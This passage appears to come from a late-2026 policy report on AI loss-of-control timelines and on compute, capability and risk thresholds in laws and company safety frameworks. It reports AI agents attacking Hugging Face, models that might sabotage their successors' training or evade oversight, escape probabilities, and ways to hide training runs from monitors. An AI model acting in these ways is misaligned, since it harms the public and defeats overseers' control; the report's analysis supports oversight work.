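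In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that the second will arrive before 2028. Their expectations have changed since their earlier forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, median somewhat later |
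| About the end of 2025 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

The main reason for the latest change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution made progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They then used several methods to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Several rely on METR's estimate and others on figures that Anthropic or its staff reported, so an error in either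 could move several of the dates together.

Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global risks, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, as Digg reported in late November. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, a much lower standard than beating the top experts at everything.

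### A date for capable AI is not a date for losing control

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that people often confuse. AI could first reach a certain ability, then take over AI research, then pass a point where human decisions no longer change the outcome, and only later be visibly in charge. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and says that reaching that point of no return the same year is realistic but unlikely.

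Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability differ from forecasts of when humans will lose control of it, because capability is only one of the three conditions for an escape. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and the chance of losing control that year is 10 percent if it arrives and 1 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of losing control is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4 percent. Two people could agree on the 60 percent and still reach very different totals if only one of them trusts the safeguards.

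Humans could also lose control of AI before it reaches these milestones. Amodei's botnet would need great skill at hacking but not at law or biology, and people could hand over decisions to systems far below any of the milestones. Paul Christiano is one of the few prominent researchers to give a near date for the danger itself. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and that developers should pause until alignment and security are much better.

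### Calls to slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies did not pause. That May, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify a level of capability at which anyone should act.

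"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can sign such a request, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many want to slow down now.

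Amodei's September essay went further and called for slowing down now, though not for halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
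3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. Heads of rival companies also called for restraint, but Martin thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

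### Who gains from alarm

According to Axios, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's more detailed November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and waiting periods that might ruin a new competitor, and warning that models are dangerous also advertises them as powerful.

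Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported well-considered regulation for years despite such accusations, and his first step binds his own company before any other. But he comes close to what his critics suspect when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A better reply is that many of the people raising the alarm have no AI company to protect. Hinton gave up his job at Google to warn about AI. Some are harsh critics of Anthropic. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pursuing self-improving AI. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and investors in AI may lose money if regulation slows its development.

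A financial interest matters most when outsiders cannot check a company's claims, as with much of the evidence that research at Anthropic has become faster.

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

AI researchers' knowledge of how their systems work does not make them good forecasters. In a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In a similar survey little more than a year later, that date was 2047, a shift of 13 years that suggests the forecast is not a dependable guide.

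Specialist forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report three months later.

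The group deserves credit for publishing numbers that others can check. But these errors concern the speed of progress, which is easier to predict than loss of control because it has been measured for a long time. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher odds to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people who have predicted ordinary events unusually well. No AI takeover has ever happened, so neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' past results establish who is right about the odds of one.

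*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. They may be unaware of good arguments for concern, or people who already worry may be more likely to study the subject. The term "doom" is also ambiguous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

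Surveys are therefore better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

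## Thresholds based on training compute

Most laws aimed at frontier models apply above a set amount of training compute. Lawmakers chose it mainly because they can count it. Compute doesn't measure whether people can control a model, and nobody has linked any particular amount of it to a loss of control.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of training compute in detail. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a law can require protection against theft before there is a model to steal or test. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. If a developer uses less compute to avoid regulation, it gets a weaker model with the same methods, whereas it might be able to lower a benchmark score and lose very little.

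Training runs that use more compute also cost more. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. Most universities and start-ups spend well below either amount.

Training a model with more compute usually lowers its loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and more capable models can pose more risk. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because each of these three relationships is loose. The correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 if each relationship had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the two. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society copes with failures.

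### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

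Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under the 10^26 threshold in several other laws.

Some models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

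An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 5,000 chips would take ten or eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the models' weights. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model exceeded the general threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington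 think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in later US bills to the order.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the European Commission can reject the argument.

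The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the threshold, and the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives 10^25.

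California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and required their developers to be able to shut them down completely. Fine-tuning such a model, meaning training it further, would have created a new covered model if it cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, falling chip prices would have increased the compute needed for a model to be covered, even if the law stayed the same. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computing per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 3.4 × 10^26 by the end of 2026.

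Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also sets its threshold at 10^26, and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. New York uses 10^26 too, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

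SB 53 doesn't require developers to report everything a model does, even if the model crosses the compute threshold. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell below the law's separate threshold for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

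South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree places safety duties on systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are. That month, the Guardian reported that officials acknowledged no model in the world met the threshold. Yet Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Either the other conditions excluded Grok 4 or the officials did not rely on outside estimates.

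### Compute caps in proposed treaties

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could not easily break the ban.

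| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^24 (draft treaty) | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California, New York, South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The treaty's threshold is low because its purpose differs from that of the EU's rules. A model above the EU threshold faces tests and paperwork, so the EU can cover some models that aren't dangerous and leave the largest training runs legal. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence needs a threshold that stays below the dangerous amount of compute even after training methods improve, and this one would prohibit models that companies already sell. That ban would be very hard to justify unless the danger is as great as the institute believes.

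### The same compute buys more each year

The best-known critic of these thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

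One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. The difference in size overstates the difference in compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

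In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, it would have fallen about 23-fold in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so a model trained today with 4 × 10^23 FLOP could match one that took 10^25 FLOP then. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which implies a reduction of anywhere from 6-fold to 150-fold.

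Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. A technique that makes a frontier run four times as efficient might barely help a university's model. This slows the spread of dangerous abilities to cheap models, but it does not stop a rich company from building a stronger model below the same compute threshold.

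More direct evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after the first stage. A commenter there points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most."

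If the disclosure is right, a 10^26 threshold excludes most of a leading company's releases from 2026. It had already excluded at least one notable model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored highest on RepliBench's self-replication tests. In early 2025 Anthropic said that this was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), so it would have met neither part of SB 1047's definition.

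The disclosure is also a problem for treaties that rely on counting chips. backslashN cites a plan that would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Governments would have to find more clusters as the compute needed for a frontier model falls.

### Ability added after the main training run

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This was reasonable in 2024 because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute, scaling laws described only pretraining, and developers modify finished models so often that recounting each time would be a burden. But even then, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could help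 a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute.

That advice now looks dated because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or successful actions. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have judged the two models nearly equal. The EU's approach remains more suitable because, under a recital of the AI Act, regulators should add up the compute from all stages of training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data.

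Counting every stage of training still leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Without any further training, a model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. In one set of results it reproduces, performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But a model as old as GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times as much compute. A threshold based on training compute would not distinguish a customer's agent from one allowed to reason for as long as some agents in the Hugging Face incident.

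A regulator could add run-time compute to the total, but the total would then depend on each user's settings and might not be known until after harm had occurred. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) support compute thresholds but caution in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the amount of run-time compute equivalent to a given amount of training compute could differ from task to task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some systems, which would be easier to apply than a combined total.

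Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, opens another gap in compute thresholds. The small model can pick up abilities that were expensive to develop in the large one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its reasoning model R1. The best-known of these small models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. By the formula, its original training, before distillation, had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

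Counting the computation used to make the examples would hardly change that. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, producing them all took about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on. To close the gap, a law would also have to count part of the larger model's training, and it would need a rule for models trained on the output of a competitor's chatbot or on text anyone can download.

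Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less compute than training a small one. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies another company's model counts as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that amount, even when it removes a model's safeguards.

### How many models cross the line

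Capable models can fall below a compute threshold, but a growing number of models exceed it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a middle estimate of 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26 FLOP, and projects that the number of new models above these thresholds will rise each year.

Such numbers worry people who think the EU's threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

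The same argument is now being made in Washington. On November 30, David Sacks objected that a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. He said the cutoff was about 100 times below leading models, which he associated with 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens this comparison because most of that year's Claude models were at most ten times above the cutoff, though the very largest models may well use 10^27 FLOP.

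Sacks's point about cost is stronger. Based on Heim and Koessler's prices and their rate of decline, a training run of 10^25 operations would now cost about $3 million, which a modest start-up can afford. Whether the rule would hurt that start-up depends on the duties it imposes. A one-page notification would cost almost nothing, but months of outside testing could cost more than the training run.

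### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's evidence but think she misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, compute should serve only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of a model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. They point to similar filters elsewhere, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of starting a full ecological risk assessment only once a contaminant's concentration passes a set level.

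Using a compute threshold only to select models for further testing is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. Suppose 20 models exceed the threshold and only two are dangerous. Later tests can clear the other 18, at the cost of testing them. But if a third dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody is required to test it, however good the later tests are. Efficiency gains and distillation mostly cause this second kind of error, where a dangerous model is missed.

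A filter therefore needs some way to bring in models below the threshold, and the laws differ on this. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models, although somebody has to notice them first. California's legislators removed their mechanism when they amended SB 53 to address opposition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes included excluding models under the compute threshold and striking the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions. The final act, held in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but leaves them to later legislation.

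A compute threshold also has to be hard to evade. Developers report their own compute, so regulators need an independent way to check it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a developer could hide a frontier-scale training run by spreading it across many small sites, which newer training methods make more practical. It recommends registering clusters above a certain speed or memory size, tracking chips, examining company accounts and relying on whistleblowers. These measures matter much more for a treaty that bans training than for the EU's rules, because a company selling a model in Europe has less to gain from hiding a run.

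### Who should change the number, and in which direction

According to Heim and Koessler, a compute threshold may need to be lowered as better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute. It may need to be raised if evidence shows that models just above it are harmless, or if it covers a growing number of small developers. For loss of control, the case for lowering it is stronger than it was in 2024, because models trained with near or below 10^26 FLOP are now among the most capable. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP to cover fewer models, most of the Claude models in Anthropic's disclosure would no longer be covered automatically.

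Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, without a new law. SB 1047 would have gone further by having an agency update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to the bill text from the California Legislature. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. It has been collecting public comments on what should count as a frontier model or developer through a form on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

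A relative threshold would rise automatically as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 and keep the regulator's workload steady. But a model does not become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered even though its abilities had not changed.

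Thresholds may also need more frequent updates than before. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs and better methods both lower loss, and the loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed to the acceleration. If better methods account for much of it, an update schedule that assumes the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months would be too slow.

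Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using loss to slow development. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Such a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

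## Thresholds based on capability or risk

A capability threshold bases a developer's duties on what a model can do, rather than on how much computation was used to train it. Setting one means naming a dangerous ability, choosing a test for it, picking the result at which duties begin, and deciding what the duties are. In a hypothetical example, a regulator worried about self-replication could have testers ask an agent to copy itself to a new server inside a closed network. If the agent succeeded in more than 20 percent of attempts, the developer would have to keep it off the open internet until outside reviewers had checked the safeguards.

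A capability threshold has to be low enough to leave time to react. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months and a developer tests every six months, that length can almost triple between tests. A developer that considers 90-hour tasks dangerous should therefore start its precautions when an agent can complete tasks of about 30 hours.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them decide what those are, so companies set most of the thresholds in use today.

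### The levels in current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds that bear on control. One covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage, permanently raising the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply soonest to systems used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. The other covers automated research. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

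The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

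The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has levels for accelerating and automating AI research. Its level for "instrumental reasoning" comes closest to addressing control directly. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

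The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But each developer sets its own capability levels. These must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the developer's models can already do. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach that level.

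| Framework | Level | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Plausible ability to commit irreversible sabotage | A published account of the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing all its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
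| OpenAI, April 2025 | High in self-improvement | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical in self-improvement | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Accelerated or automated AI research | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a safety argument even before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Instrumental reasoning, first level | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
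| EU Code, July 2025 | Set by each developer | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable before the developer goes ahead |

The first versions of all three companies' frameworks, from 2023 and 2024, each had a threshold for self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. OpenAI has since moved this ability to a list of research topics without thresholds, and the other two companies have dropped it from their lists. Anthropic still considers escape as one path to catastrophe, but a model that was good at copying itself and mediocre at research might cross none of the thresholds in the table.

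Anthropic has also changed its research threshold several times. From October 2024, the threshold included a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed this to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The July version instead requires progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. This threshold is probably harder to reach because it compares progress with the fastest period instead of an average. But it is easier in another respect, since nobody has to show that one particular model caused the acceleration.

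The February revision made a larger change by ending Anthropic's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits to meeting the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that competitors are meeting it too. It argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances. This problem is real, but any company could use the same reasoning to avoid ever stopping, so it supports binding rules better than voluntary ones. Anthropic itself concludes that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must produce a safety case and whether the case is good enough.

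### Has anyone crossed a level?

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, so its effective resources grow ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, an improvement that would normally take three years.

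Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour this implies. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. If that computing power stays on its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on a roughly tenfold increase in labour. The model is very simple, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

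People disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version that METR read, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who was not involved in METR's investigation, interprets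 its findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

METR's estimate has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so it is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If duties depend on that difference, the developer can in effect choose when they begin. Starting them as soon as the plausible range includes 2 would make them harder to postpone. The timing matters because Anthropic's plans for this level include outside review, and Anthropic decides when the level has been reached, though in this case it had invited METR in anyway.

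On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI published the model's system card, its safety documentation, two days later. This classification led to stronger safeguards and a release, which the 2025 framework allows once OpenAI has decided what safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

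OpenAI still tests for self-improvement only at the lower of its two levels. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for High but none for Critical. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels, but Google has released several models since then.

### Limits on estimated risk

A capability threshold is based on what an AI system can do, while a risk threshold caps the estimated probability of a given harm, which also depends on safeguards and surroundings. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how developers could use risk thresholds, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

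Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A regulator allows each developer at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that one of its models escapes and causes a catastrophe. The developer estimates a 1 percent chance that a model will try to escape in a given year, a 10 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5 percent chance that a successful escape ends in catastrophe. The estimated risk is

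0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 5 in 100,000. The developer has to reduce it fivefold, for example by containing the model well enough to lower the chance of a successful escape from 10 percent to 2 percent.

A risk threshold takes safeguards into account. A very capable model in a sealed laboratory might stay under the limit while a weaker one with access to a power grid exceeds it. Setting the limit also requires someone to state openly how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have to specify whether the limit applies to each developer or to all of them combined, because ten developers that each run a 1 in 100,000 risk together run a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

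The inputs are hard to estimate because no AI system has escaped and caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. A regulator relying on experience alone would need about 300,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per year. Estimates from tests and judgement can be far off. If each of the three inputs in the example could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.2 in 100,000, which is well within the legal limit, to 135 in 100,000, which is more than a hundred times the limit.

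The inputs can also rise together. A more capable model may be better at escaping and at doing damage afterwards, and if all three inputs doubled, the risk would be eight times as high. Incidents are little help in estimating the first input, because the known rates of unauthorised attacks range from one in 120 million transcripts to one in five test runs, depending on the conditions.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. In the example, if the other two estimates stay fixed, the chance of a successful escape must not exceed 0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.05), or 2 percent. The developer can test this, at least roughly, by running escape attempts against its own safeguards. The other two estimates are still guesses, but they are written down where others can challenge them. Koessler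 and colleagues also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set the risk limit.

Current frameworks do not set numerical limits of this kind. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not specify an acceptable probability. Anthropic rates risk in words. Its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Neither rating can be compared with the 1 in 10,000 limit for damage to a reactor core. Anthropic's August report breaks the risk into the probability of misalignment, the expected harm, and the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone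 can put numbers in it.

### Outright prohibitions

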